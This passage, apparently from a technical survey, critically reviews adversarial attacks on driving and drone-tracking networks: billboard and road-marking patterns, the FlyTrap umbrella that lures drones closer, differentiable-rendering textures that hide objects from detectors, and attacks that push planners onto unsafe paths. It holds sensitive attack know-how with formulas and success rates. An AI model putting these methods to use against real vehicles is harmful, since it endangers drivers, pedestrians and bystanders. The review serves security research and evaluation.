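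Zhou and colleagues attacked the Epoch network and three variants of NVIDIA's design. The average error for the original NVIDIA design was above 10 degrees in six of the seven scenes, and the largest average for any network and scene was 41.93 degrees. For one variant the average ranged from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees. The team attributes this variant's robustness partly to dropout and partly to training on images cropped to the road surface. The cropping seems the better explanation, because engineers normally switch dropout off after training, and a network trained on the road surface should respond less to a billboard.

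For their physical test, the team placed a six-by-four-foot billboard (about 1.8 by 1.2 metres) beside a straight campus road. They recorded the training videos at 10 mph and the test videos at 20 mph, starting about 30 metres away, so each test approach lasted roughly three and a half seconds. The table gives the average steering error when the team inserted the pattern into the training videos digitally, and the average error after they printed it. The last column gives the percentage of frames with an error above 19.8 degrees.

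| Conditions | Intended direction | Digital | Printed | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

The errors all went in the intended direction, which random drift would be unlikely to produce. In the table, the printed patterns produced between 32 and 77 percent of the digital error, and about half on average. These figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' statement that the printed result is in many cases only slightly below the digital one. The digital errors also differ considerably between conditions, which suggests that the team may have trained separate patterns for sun, cloud and dusk. If so, no single pattern had to work in all three.

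Kong and colleagues attacked DAVE-2 and two networks from the Udacity competition, Cg23 and Rambo, after rebuilding all three to process 20-frame slices instead of single images. For the physical test, they also drove past a printed sign at 20 mph and analysed the recordings afterwards. With the attack version of one advertisement, the steering error averaged 3.2 degrees over the first ten frames and 11.2 degrees over the last ten. With the original, the error never exceeded 2.2 degrees.

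The largest steering errors in any single frame were 21.85 degrees in the digital tests and 19.17 degrees in the physical ones, though the paper's introduction describes both as shifts in the "average" steering angle. The 19.17-degree error occurred in the last frame of a drive whose average error was 4.8 degrees. The squared error of 73.94 reported for DAVE-2 in the physical test is exactly the average over the 20 frames of the other drive, so it appears to come from one pass by one sign.

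### From steering error to distance off track

Zhou and colleagues convert an angle error into a distance with the formula

$$v\cdot i\cdot\sin(\alpha'-\alpha),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $i$ the time between steering decisions, $\alpha$ the original steering angle and $\alpha'$ the altered one. At 20 m/s, with 0.1 seconds between decisions and an error of 10 degrees, this gives

$$20\times0.1\times\sin10^\circ\approx0.35\text{ m}$$

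per decision. The threshold of 19.8 degrees comes from the same formula. At 20 mph, an error of that size held for a third of a second would put the car one metre off track. A third of a second is ten frames of video, yet the percentages in the table count each frame separately.

If ten errors of 10 degrees simply added up, the car would be 3.5 metres off track after a second, about the width of a lane. But the next frame shows the road from the car's new position, and the driving network may steer back. Suppose that it removes a fifth of the current offset $y$ at each decision, which would almost eliminate an offset in two seconds, the recovery time built into DAVE-2's training labels. Then

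$$y_{n+1}=0.8\,y_n+0.35 .$$

Ten errors in a row now leave the car 1.56 metres off track instead of 3.5, and the offset never exceeds 1.75 metres however long the errors continue. After a single error, the offset falls from 35 centimetres to 4 within a second.

That calculation assumes the network corrects as well as it would without the attack. The same network is processing the pattern, so its corrections might weaken or disappear. The pattern might also lose its effect once the car reaches a position the training videos didn't cover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the network can quickly correct a steering error using the next frame, which is why they tried to cause one in every frame. They also say that a real test would need an autonomous vehicle, which they didn't have.

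The formula also treats a steering error as an immediate change in the car's direction of travel. The Udacity data record the angle of the steering wheel. In a car with a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and 2.7 metres between the axles, turning the wheel by 10 degrees turns the front tyres by only about 0.7 degrees. At 20 m/s, that moves the car sideways by about 1 centimetre in a tenth of a second, whereas the formula gives 35 centimetres. But the car's heading keeps changing while the error lasts, so after one second the car is 0.86 metres off track. If the victim networks' outputs are also steering-wheel angles, the formula greatly exaggerates the effect of brief errors.

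Kong's team came a little closer to testing the attack in motion. A person drove past the sign at 5 mph and imitated the network's steering errors by hand, holding each for one second. The car reached the kerb after ten seconds and deviated from its path by up to 1.5 metres. The deviation was 0.47 metres with the original sign and 0.29 metres with random noise, so drift or imprecise steering may account for a good part of the effect. The team gives one figure per sign and doesn't estimate how much repeated drives would differ.

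Of the three studies, only Patel's let the victim network drive. The study used the CARLA simulator and attacked a network that takes a 200 by 88 pixel image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and speed. The network's developers had disturbed the car during training so that the network would learn to recover. In one scenario, a changing sequence of images made a car on a straight road cross to the wrong side. The same sequence also worked in simulated rain with traffic, where the car hit an oncoming vehicle. In the other scenario, the images made the car go straight instead of turning right.

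These runs show that a pattern can overcome a network's corrections long enough to change where a simulated car goes. Patel and colleagues present them as example trajectories and give no success rate over repeated runs. A single static image was enough for the right-turn attack but failed on the straight road, so how much a changing display helped depended on the manoeuvre. The 2019 tests didn't involve a physical screen, although *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) describes its approach as physically realisable.

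### Drawing a drone closer

Xie and colleagues' FlyTrap attack targets a drone that follows a person. The person opens an umbrella printed with a learned pattern. The drone's tracker locks onto a small part of the umbrella, so the bounding box it reports shrinks and the drone flies closer.

The training objective, slightly simplified, is

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[w_1\,\overline{\|B-B^{*}\|}\;-\;w_2\,\overline{\log s}\;+\;w_3\,R(p)\Big].$$

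Here $B$ is the tracker's predicted box, $B^*$ is a smaller box centred on the umbrella, $s$ is the tracker's confidence, and the bars are averages over video frames, candidate boxes and simulated distances. The confidence term matters because a typical drone controller ignores low-confidence boxes, so a small box with low confidence would make the drone stop instead of approach. The transformations $T$ tilt and rotate the umbrella slightly and vary the colours, lighting and noise.

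By the distance rule given earlier, a box that is always the same fraction of its true width draws the drone in only once. To bring the drone from 12 metres to 0.5 metres, that box would have to be about 4 percent of its true width, ignoring the difference in size between person and umbrella. FlyTrap therefore trains on a series of simulated distances, so that the box shrinks further as the drone approaches. The printed pattern doesn't change, but the camera resolves finer detail at close range, and the tracker can lock onto a smaller part of the pattern.

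Xie and colleagues define the shrink rate as a ratio of areas but prove their distance rule with lengths. If the area of the box falls to a quarter, its width halves, so the drone should stop at half the original distance, not a quarter. Their rule therefore predicts a closer approach than the geometry supports when the shrink rate is measured by area.

The team filmed four people in several outdoor locations, using 11,898 frames for training and 13,594 for evaluation. They attacked MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older convolutional tracker. As a baseline, they put a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. The score below is the percentage of frames in which the tracker's box was inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence, averaged over a range of thresholds and the four trackers.

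| Evaluation videos | Photograph | FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Same people and places as in training | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

The pattern still works on new people in new places, though less often, so it is universal enough to be useful. It scored higher in new places than in familiar ones, probably because the videos of new places were easier. Without the simulated approach in training, the learned pattern scored only 33.9 percent on familiar scenes, no better than the photograph.

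These scores come from recorded video. For their white-box test of the whole loop, the team built a tracking drone, but for safety an experimenter carried it instead of flying it. Starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, the experimenter moved the drone towards the umbrella until the box had returned to its original size. The two patterns trained with the simulated approach brought the drone within 0.5 metres of the umbrella every time, and the four trained without it never did.

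The success rates of 86 to 100 percent at 9 and 6 metres are less informative because several starting distances were already within 9 metres. The drone was carried rather than flown, so the tests also left out momentum, delay, and any sudden movement that might make a flying drone lose its target.

Three commercial drones flew ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, and never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight, but both follow at about 2 metres by default, so they had little distance left to close. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. None of the drones reacted in ten tests with a plain black umbrella, so the umbrella alone probably did not cause the effect.

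Only one of the team's patterns worked on the commercial drones, and the team had trained it against MixFormer without the simulated approach. In tests between the four known trackers, patterns trained without the approach also transferred better, scoring 13.1 percent on trackers they were not trained against, compared with 4.0 percent for patterns trained with it. Training with the approach gave the best results with full access to the tracker but the worst without it. The commercial flights show that these drones are vulnerable, but not that FlyTrap's main innovation is needed to exploit the weakness. The successful pattern resembles a standing person, so a printed photograph of a person would have been an informative comparison in those flights.

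The team trained at distances of up to 20 metres, the usual tracking limit for such drones, and found some effect at 30 to 40 metres. In simulation, the attack tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30 degrees.

### Compared with a perturbation for each frame

Kong's digital tests allow a rough comparison of how much control an attacker gives up with a fixed pattern. They included the single-step fast gradient sign method, applied to the whole image, and a version that computes a pattern for the sign alone from the middle frame of the slice. Averaging their squared steering errors over the seven scenes gives the following, in squared degrees:

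| Victim model | Original sign | Sign pattern from one frame | PhysGAN sign | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 103.4 | 160.8 |
| Cg23 | 3.7 | 40.7 | 73.5 | 145.5 |
| Rambo | 4.9 | 15.8 | 81.0 | 163.6 |

The PhysGAN sign caused between half and two-thirds of the squared error of the whole-image attack, although it covered only a small part of each frame. Its typical error was 9 or 10 degrees, compared with 12 or 13 for the whole-image attack. The pattern computed from one frame caused much less error, as would be expected from the reasoning behind the expected-loss objective, though it was also computed with only one gradient step. The whole-image attack was weak, so a longer search on each frame would probably widen the gap between it and the sign.

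Steering error on recorded frames measures only part of the difference in control between malware and a fixed pattern. Malware can change its target as the vehicle moves, and the attack policy in Yoon and colleagues' experiments chose a new one ten times a second. A fixed pattern doesn't give the attacker this choice, although FlyTrap shows that the pattern's effect can be designed to vary with distance. The pattern also stops working once it leaves the camera's view. Patel's screen gives the attacker some of that choice, but it needs power and a camera that measures the victim's position.

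Unlike a perturbation inside the software, a pattern on a billboard or an umbrella is visible to anyone passing by, though they may not find it odd. Xie and colleagues showed 200 people nine umbrellas, eight of them ordinary commercial designs, and only ten picked the FlyTrap pattern as the most suspicious. Kong and colleagues call their signs "visually indistinguishable" from the originals, but they base this on the discriminator and on example images, not on a test with observers.

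The main advantage of a fixed pattern over malware is that it requires no access to the vehicle during the attack. However, all the patterns in these studies were trained using gradients from a known network, and Zhou's and Kong's teams also recorded the stretch of road where they later tested their signs. FlyTrap's weak transfer between trackers suggests that an attacker without a close copy of the victim model would lose most of the effect.

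## Passing a training signal through the vehicle and the simulator

An attacker who trains a pattern for a billboard or road marking wants to change the vehicle's path, but most of the attacks described so far calculate the training signal from the network's output instead. A simulator can calculate the vehicle's path past a given pattern, but common simulators can't calculate how changing one pixel of the pattern would change that path.

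### Where the derivative is missing

Let $p$ be the pattern, $s_t$ the state of the vehicle and its surroundings at time $t$, and $I$ the renderer, which draws the camera image. With $f$, $C$ and $F$ again standing for the victim model, the controller and the physics, one time step is

$$x_t=I(s_t,p),\qquad o_t=f(x_t),\qquad u_t=C(o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,u_t).$$

The pattern affects the image $x_t$, the image affects the network's output $o_t$, the output affects the control command $u_t$, and the command moves the vehicle. By the chain rule, a small change in the pattern changes the next state by

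$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{dp}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{dp}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,C'f'\left(\frac{\partial I}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial I}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{dp}\right).$$

An attacker with white-box access has $f'$, and can usually obtain $C'$ easily if they know the controller. The derivatives of $I$ and $F$ are missing. CARLA and AirSim both run on Unreal Engine, a video game engine that returns a picture and a new position but no derivatives of either.

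The term $\partial I/\partial s$ describes how the view changes when the vehicle moves, so the calculation needs it to account for the vehicle's self-correction. In the earlier example of a car that keeps steering back while a pattern pushes it sideways, leaving out this term would more than double the pattern's calculated effect after ten decisions.

Some attacks can still work when the gradient leaves out part of the chain. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) optimised the motion of other cars in CARLA, rather than images, to cause collisions. Because these cars' controls directly change their positions, they used a gradient through a simple model of vehicle motion and ignored the path through the renderer and the driving network. Their success rate was 20 percent higher than that of gradient-free search. They could also compute the full gradient for one victim, but it gave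 worse results on the same computing budget.

A pattern influences the vehicle only through the image and the network, so its gradient is zero when the terms for those two steps are missing. An attacker must therefore either use a method that doesn't need those terms, such as reinforcement learning, or find a substitute for them.

### A thousand drives to set a few numbers

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues did not use gradients in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). They added black lines to the road in CARLA, let the victim network drive over them, and scored the result. Their main victim network had learned to imitate human driving from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. They only needed to be able to run the network in the simulator, without access to its parameters.

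Each drive took 20 to 40 seconds. A grid search over the four adjustable parameters of a pair of lines would have needed 12,960 drives, which is three to six days at that rate, though the paper estimates 45. The team instead used Bayesian optimisation, with 400 drives on random patterns followed by 600 on patterns the algorithm chose.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untested pattern, the model predicts a score and an uncertainty. The next drive tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement,

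$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;J(p)-J_{\text{best}})\big],$$

where $J(p)$ is the pattern's unknown score and $J_{\text{best}}$ the best score yet. Suppose the best is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.22. One with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the algorithm tries it first, although it will probably score below 10.

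The team compared three scores. The table gives the percentage of the 600 guided drives in which the car left its lane:

| Score to maximise | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles in one direction | 81.8% | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 42.8% |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

Summing the steering angles works badly when the car swerves and recovers, because the two movements cancel. The absolute change adds them. Distance from the normal path did worse than steering, which is more surprising because the path is closer to what the attacker cares about. It may have done worse because it compares the car's positions at the same moments, so a car that drives faster or slower along its usual path scores well without leaving its lane.

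Collision rates depended heavily on the road. When the search scored patterns by the absolute change in steering, 95.2 percent of the guided drives on the right turn ended in a collision, compared with 7.5 percent on the straight road and none on the left turn. These rates cover drives made during the search, which tests more patterns like those that have already worked, so they are not the success rate of one finished pattern.

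Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without committing an infraction. They recorded the steering angles for the turn they wanted, then searched for lines that would reproduce them. This was much harder than making the car leave its lane. For four of the six combinations of turns, between 14.3 and 25.9 percent of attempts succeeded. Only 1.4 percent succeeded in changing a right turn into a left one, and none in changing a straight crossing into a left turn.

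The method suits patterns with a few parameters. A billboard image has thousands of pixel values, and a thousand drives would provide very little information about most of them.

### Replacing the drives with recorded frames

A year later, members of the same group found a cheaper approximation. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, recorded three drives along the unaltered road, one of them normal and the others with small random steering errors. For each frame, they measured how a flat shape on the road would appear from that position and how the light would change its colour. During the search, they pasted coloured rectangles into the recorded frames by

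$$x=(1-V)\odot\tilde{x}+V\odot(Ac+b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the recorded frame, $V$ marks the pixels the rectangle covers, $c$ is its paint colour, and $A$ and $b$ convert that colour to its appearance in the frame. The derivative with respect to colour follows directly. For the rectangle's shape, the team approximated the derivative by interpolating between slightly different shapes.

This gives $\partial I/\partial p$ but neither $\partial I/\partial s$ nor the derivatives of $F$. The car in the recordings never responds to the pattern. The drives with steering errors partly make up for this, because the pattern must also mislead the network when the car is off centre and would normally steer back.

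Yang and colleagues then tested the finished patterns in 40 CARLA scenarios, with the victim network driving. They report stronger attacks than those found by Bayesian optimisation, often by a wide margin, with an order of magnitude fewer simulator runs. An approximate gradient therefore helped more than an exact score for each drive, at least with 4 to 35 parameters to set. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, the attack needed white-box access to the network.

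### A gradient through learned dynamics

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, tried to keep the vehicle's response in the calculation. Their victim drove in CarRacing, a simple game with a greyscale view of the track from above. The attacker supplied a target image with the car in the desired place, and trained a pattern of 25 by 30 pixels beside the track to minimise

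$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

over $T=25$ time steps.

To obtain the missing derivatives, the team trained a network to predict the next frame from the current frame and the victim's action. While collecting training data, they added random noise to the victim's actions so that the data would also include frames with the car off the track. Known equations of motion gave the car's position at each step, and a differentiable warp drew the pattern where it would appear from that position.

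The printed algorithm follows only part of the chain that the published objective describes. After each predicted frame, it fetches the real next frame from the game, so prediction errors can't build up over 25 steps. But the game provides no derivatives, so the gradient can't capture how an early steering change affects later frames. It can capture how that change affects the pattern's later position on screen, and perhaps the prediction network's memory of earlier steps.

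In all three scenarios, the car ended near the target position but not at the target angle. The next table compares the trained patterns with random ones. The change in actions is the mean squared difference from normal driving, and the last two columns give the change in the game's reward.

| Scenario | Actions, random | Actions, trained | Reward, random | Reward, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
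| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

Training roughly doubled the change in actions in the first two scenarios. On the right turn, a random pattern changed the actions three-quarters as much as the trained one, but reduced the victim's reward only a third as much. This suggests that training affected which actions changed as well as how much they changed.

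The experiment doesn't show how much the dynamics model contributed, because the team compared the attack only with random patterns, not with a pattern trained only to change the victim's actions. The overhead view makes the task easier than a forward-facing camera would, since the pattern stays the same size in the image as the car approaches. Even so, the attack weakened when Buddareddygari and colleagues extended it from 25 steps to 30, because the pattern went out of view before the end.

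### Derivatives from the renderer itself

Pasting and warping work for flat patterns, but a pattern on a curved object needs a model of the object's surface and lighting. A differentiable renderer provides this model and, like any renderer, computes an image from shapes, surface colours and lights. It also computes how each pixel would change if any of those inputs changed.

Suppose an object has a matte surface and a texture, which is an image wrapped around it, with values $\tau_j$. If the shapes and lights stay fixed, and light doesn't bounce from one object to another, pixel $i$ of the camera image is

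$$x_i=b_i+\sum_j A_{ij}\tau_j ,$$

where $b_i$ comes from the rest of the scene and $A_{ij}$ is the contribution of texture value $j$. The gradient of the attack loss $\ell$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tau_j}=\sum_i A_{ij}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

A point on the far side of the object has $A_{ij}=0$ for every pixel, so training doesn't change it. A point in shadow has a small $A_{ij}$. If the value is 0.9 in sunlight and 0.2 in shade, raising the texture by 0.5 brightens the pixel by 0.45 in sunlight but only 0.10 in shade. Pasting the attack pattern onto the finished image without correcting for light is equivalent to setting $A_{ij}$ to 1 everywhere.

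*ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes how attackers have used differentiable rendering to alter textures, an object's shape and pose, the lighting and the sensors. More recent attacks extend the technique to neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, two methods for building a 3D scene from photographs.

### UNDREAM and ALLUDE

Differentiable renderers lack moving traffic, elaborate weather and the other features that make game engines useful for testing. UNDREAM, the framework from Phute and colleagues, therefore connects Unreal Engine to the differentiable renderer Mitsuba. In each round, Unreal renders the scene with the current texture, and the victim model processes the images. The framework computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and passes it to Mitsuba, which has a matching copy of the object and camera. Mitsuba then computes how the texture should change, and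 the new texture goes back into Unreal.

The result is a hybrid gradient,

$$\left(\frac{\partial I_{\text{Mitsuba}}}{\partial p}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\ell(x),\qquad x=I_{\text{Unreal}}(s,p).$$

The gradient is exact if the two renderers respond to the texture in the same way, but they may differ. In heavy fog, for instance, Unreal may fade the texture while Mitsuba calculates derivatives for clear air.

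UNDREAM tests one detector, DETR. Without an attack, DETR had a perfect mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for finding objects and placing their boxes correctly. The score fell to between 40 and 45 percent when the attack could change texture values by up to 50 of 255 levels. With no effective limit, it fell to 14.3 percent for one optimiser and 15.8 percent for another, according to the results table. The paper's text gives 6.9 percent, which doesn't appear in the table.

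*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, ran a much broader test. It sampled 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations of ten objects in ten scenes with nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four optimisers and three detectors. It excluded 14 because the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack reduced the detector's mAP to below half in 40 of the remaining 86.

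The attack hid traffic lights in all eight attempts, buses in eight of ten, pedestrians in one of ten, and fire hydrants in none. It succeeded in 78 percent of cases with a fixed raised camera but only 20 percent when the camera flew over the object. The choice of optimiser and detector made no significant difference, though a study of 86 cases could easily miss a moderate one.

In these tests, the team trained a separate texture for each combination. They also trained one texture for a parked car, from one fixed viewpoint at noon, and tested it unchanged under other conditions. It reduced DETR's score to zero in all nine weather conditions from that viewpoint. The ALLUDE team describes this as suppression that doesn't vary with the weather, but a random-noise texture also reduced the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine. Training clearly helped in the other four, where random noise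 left the score between 0.53 and 1.

The moving cameras are more relevant to a vehicle, and there the trained texture did no better than noise:

| Camera path | No attack | Random noise | Trained from one view | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Close orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Distant orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

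RAUCA, a published texture trained against a different detector, beat ALLUDE's texture on every path. An accurate gradient from one viewpoint apparently helps less than making the texture work from many viewpoints, which the expected loss over views was meant to achieve. Training ALLUDE's texture along the moving paths would have tested this directly.

Both frameworks supply $\partial I/\partial p$ and the derivative of the detector. In both, the camera follows a preset path regardless of the detector's output. The chain includes no controller or physics, so no gradient passes from a missed detection to the vehicle's next position. If a vehicle acted on the detector's output, its response to a missed detection could move the camera to an angle at which the texture no longer prevents detection.

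### The cost of a photorealistic chain

Even a complete set of derivatives might require too many computing resources to use. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) worked out the resources needed for planners that turn video from six cameras into a path. They altered another vehicle's motion, not the images, to create dangerous situations for retraining the planners. Their problem still includes the renderer, because the planner needs images of the other vehicle moving.

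Rendering one 5.4-second clip took about 1.4 GPU-hours. One attack needs on the order of sixty renders, or about 84 GPU-hours, not counting the computation of derivatives. For a set of 50 scenes, the team estimates roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

Distilling each planner into a surrogate avoided this. The surrogate keeps the planner's final layers, frozen, and replaces everything before them with a small network that receives the true positions of cars and lanes. The small network learns to reproduce the internal features that the planner computes from images. The search through the surrogate took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus 70 to render the 50 finished scenes. Retraining on those scenes roughly halved each planner's collision rate in a separate simulator.

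Most of the computing time goes to the generative video model that draws the scenes. A CARLA drive takes less than a minute. Attacks on recorded frames need no renderer. In one such attack, *Off the Rails* (2026), the gradient runs only from a planner's loss to the pixels, and optimising the perturbations took two to five minutes per driving log.

An image attack can't use this shortcut either, because the surrogate contains no image processing and so has no pixels to differentiate with respect to. Seyam and colleagues justify leaving out image processing by showing that the planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96 percent of their collisions. But an image attack is meant to cause the perception errors that this surrogate omits.

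The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Access needed | Reported computation | Main inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian search | Runs of the victim in a simulator | 1,000 drives of 20 to 40 seconds | Practical only for a few parameters |
| Pasting onto recorded frames | Victim's gradients and recorded drives | An order of magnitude fewer drives | The car doesn't respond during training |
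| Learned dynamics | Victim's gradients, recorded transitions and the vehicle's equations of motion | 1,000 passes of 25 steps, plus training the model | Errors in predicted frames |
| Differentiable rendering | Detector's gradients and a 3D model of the object | 4 to 80 gradient batches per texture in ALLUDE's main test | The camera path is fixed |
| Distilled planner | Planner's parameters and internal features | 30 GPU-hours of search for 50 scenes | No images, so no image attack |

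### Optimising against the errors of a substitute

Every substitute in that table contains errors, and an optimiser seeks them out. Suppose the true gradient for pixel $i$ is $g_i$, the substitute's gradient is $g_i+e_i$, and the attacker shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction the substitute recommends. The predicted and actual gains are

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i+e_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i+e_i).$$

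If the errors in the substitute's gradient are independent of the true gradient but follow the same distribution, the actual gain averages half the predicted one. If both are normally distributed around zero and the errors are typically twice as large, the actual gain averages a fifth of the predicted one. Random patterns aren't overestimated in this way, because their changes are as likely to go against an error as with it. A substitute can therefore give accurate results on ordinary images and still badly overestimate the effect of a pattern optimised against it.

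Phute and colleagues illustrate this with patches that researchers optimise outside a simulator and paste over a placeholder in the image. A pasted patch misleads the detector, but when the same patch is an object in the scene, its colours change with the light and the attack fails. The example shows why such an attack can fail but doesn't establish how often this happens.

The figures for the distilled planners concern motion instead of pixels. On ordinary driving data, 60 percent of the collisions predicted by the first surrogate and 67 percent of those predicted by the second also occurred with the real planner. The surrogates missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions. In the scenes optimised to be dangerous, the first real planner hit the other vehicle in 32 of 50 cases (64 percent) and the second in 26 of 50 (52 percent). The second planner's rate is lower than the 67 percent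 on ordinary data, as one would expect if the search had exploited the surrogate's errors, but the first planner's rate is slightly higher than its earlier 60 percent. Fifty scenes are too few to show whether the search exploited such errors, and the selection process also discarded attacks that no driver could have escaped.

An attack can also push the car to where the substitute is inaccurate. Yang's recorded drives cover only small steering errors, so the pasted frames are least reliable when a pattern has pushed the car well off its path. The noisy drives in Buddareddygari's training data reduce this problem for a learned model, but they can't cover everywhere an attack might send the car.

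Yang's and Buddareddygari's teams tested their finished patterns in the full simulator, which exposes errors in the substitute but not in the simulator itself. Boloor's search ran every candidate in CARLA, so it couldn't exploit a substitute's errors, but it may have favoured lines that work because of how CARLA draws paint and asphalt. Testing in a second simulator with a different renderer would partly check for this. Seyam's team tested their retrained planners this way, which shows that the improvement doesn't depend on the video model that drew the training scenes. None of the pattern attacks in this section was tested in a second simulator or on a real road.

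## Attacks on planning networks and vision-language driving models

The goal of an image attack depends on the victim model's output. DAVE-2 outputs a single number, so the attacker only has to push it up or down, and a slightly stronger perturbation usually causes a slightly larger error. Many newer driving networks score a list of possible paths and return the highest-scoring one. A perturbation doesn't change their output until a wrong path's score is higher than the right one's, and then the whole path changes at once.

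Vision-language driving models, which process images together with text, may write a description of the scene and base their decisions on it. An attacker can try to make the model write a particular sentence, or put a sentence in the scene for it to read.

### Steering and acceleration together

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, trained one perturbation to change a network's steering and acceleration at the same time. (The reference list of *Off the Rails* dates the paper's publication in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* to 2024.) For output $i$, frame $x_n$ and perturbation $\delta$, the loss is a version of PhysGAN's with a chosen direction:

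$$L_i(x_n,\delta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big[f_i(x_n+\delta)-f_i(x_n)\big]\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the attacker wants a larger value and −1 if they want a smaller one. The attack minimises $a_S L_S+a_A L_A$, summed over all the frames of a clip, with $a_S$ and $a_A$ as the weights for steering and acceleration.

With fixed weights, the search may spend most of its effort on whichever output is easier to change. UniAda therefore adjusts the weights as it goes. Let $r_i$ be the current loss for output $i$ divided by its loss at the start, so a smaller $r_i$ means more progress. Let $N_i$ be the size of the weighted gradient for that output. The scheme changes each weight to reduce

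$$\Big|\,N_i-\bar N\,\Big(\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\Big)^{\gamma}\Big| ,$$

where the bars are averages over the two outputs and $\gamma=10$. Suppose the perturbation has moved steering by 0.10 and acceleration by 0.32 in the network's own units. With $\beta=2$, as in the experiments, the loss ratios are 0.95 and 0.85. They are close together, but the tenth power turns them into a target gradient three times as large for steering as for acceleration.

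The attack was white-box and was tested open-loop on 14 recorded clips, seven from CARLA and seven from real drives. The goal was always to make the model steer right and accelerate. On a 0–255 scale, the perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 2 in the simulated clips and 5 in the real ones. The main baseline was DeepManeuver, a 2023 attack on steering alone.

| Victim model | Steering, UniAda | Steering, equal weights | Steering, DeepManeuver | Speed, UniAda | Speed, equal weights |
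|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS (simulated clips) | 29.2° | 22.2° | 22.6° | 22.3 km/h | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR (simulated clips) | 25.6° | 22.6° | 17.0° | 19.6 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer (real clips) | 3.54° | 3.08° | 0.61° | 11.0 km/h | 1.13 km/h |

UniAda caused steering errors 6.6, 8.6 and 2.9 degrees larger than DeepManeuver did. For CILRS, the whole gain comes from the adaptive weights, since the equal-weight version did slightly worse than DeepManeuver, and three of the seven clips account for most of the improvement. The comparison also puts DeepManeuver at a disadvantage, because it was designed to train a patch inside a simulator and Zhang and colleagues applied it to whole recorded images. They suggest this as a reason for its poor result on the real clips.

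The perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense, because the team trained and tested each one on the same clip of 15 to 66 frames. The results don't show whether a perturbation would work on the next stretch of road. Perturbations trained on CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, although the main difference between the two networks is an extra part in CILRS that predicts speed.

Attacking both outputs of CILRS caused a larger steering error than attacking steering alone, 29.2 degrees compared with 23.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pursuing each goal makes the other easier to achieve. But the steering-only attack could have chosen the same perturbation under the same pixel limit, so its search must have failed to find the best one.

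The speed errors are acceleration outputs that the team converted to km/h, not measured changes in a car's speed.

### Making a planner choose an unsafe path

*Off the Rails* introduces DERAIL, an attack on planners that choose a path from a list. It targets four planners. One, DiffusionDrive, starts from 20 typical paths, refines them in two steps and scores the results. The other three are versions of a planner called GTRS, with lists of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. The part of the network that assigns the scores is called the scoring head.

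Such a list has to cover every kind of road, so at any moment it contains many paths that the car shouldn't take. A sharp left turn may be correct at a junction and lead off the road a few seconds later. These planners don't separately check the chosen path for collisions or road edges, so only the scores keep the car from taking a dangerous one. An attacker therefore only has to make the planner give the highest score to a dangerous path already on the list.

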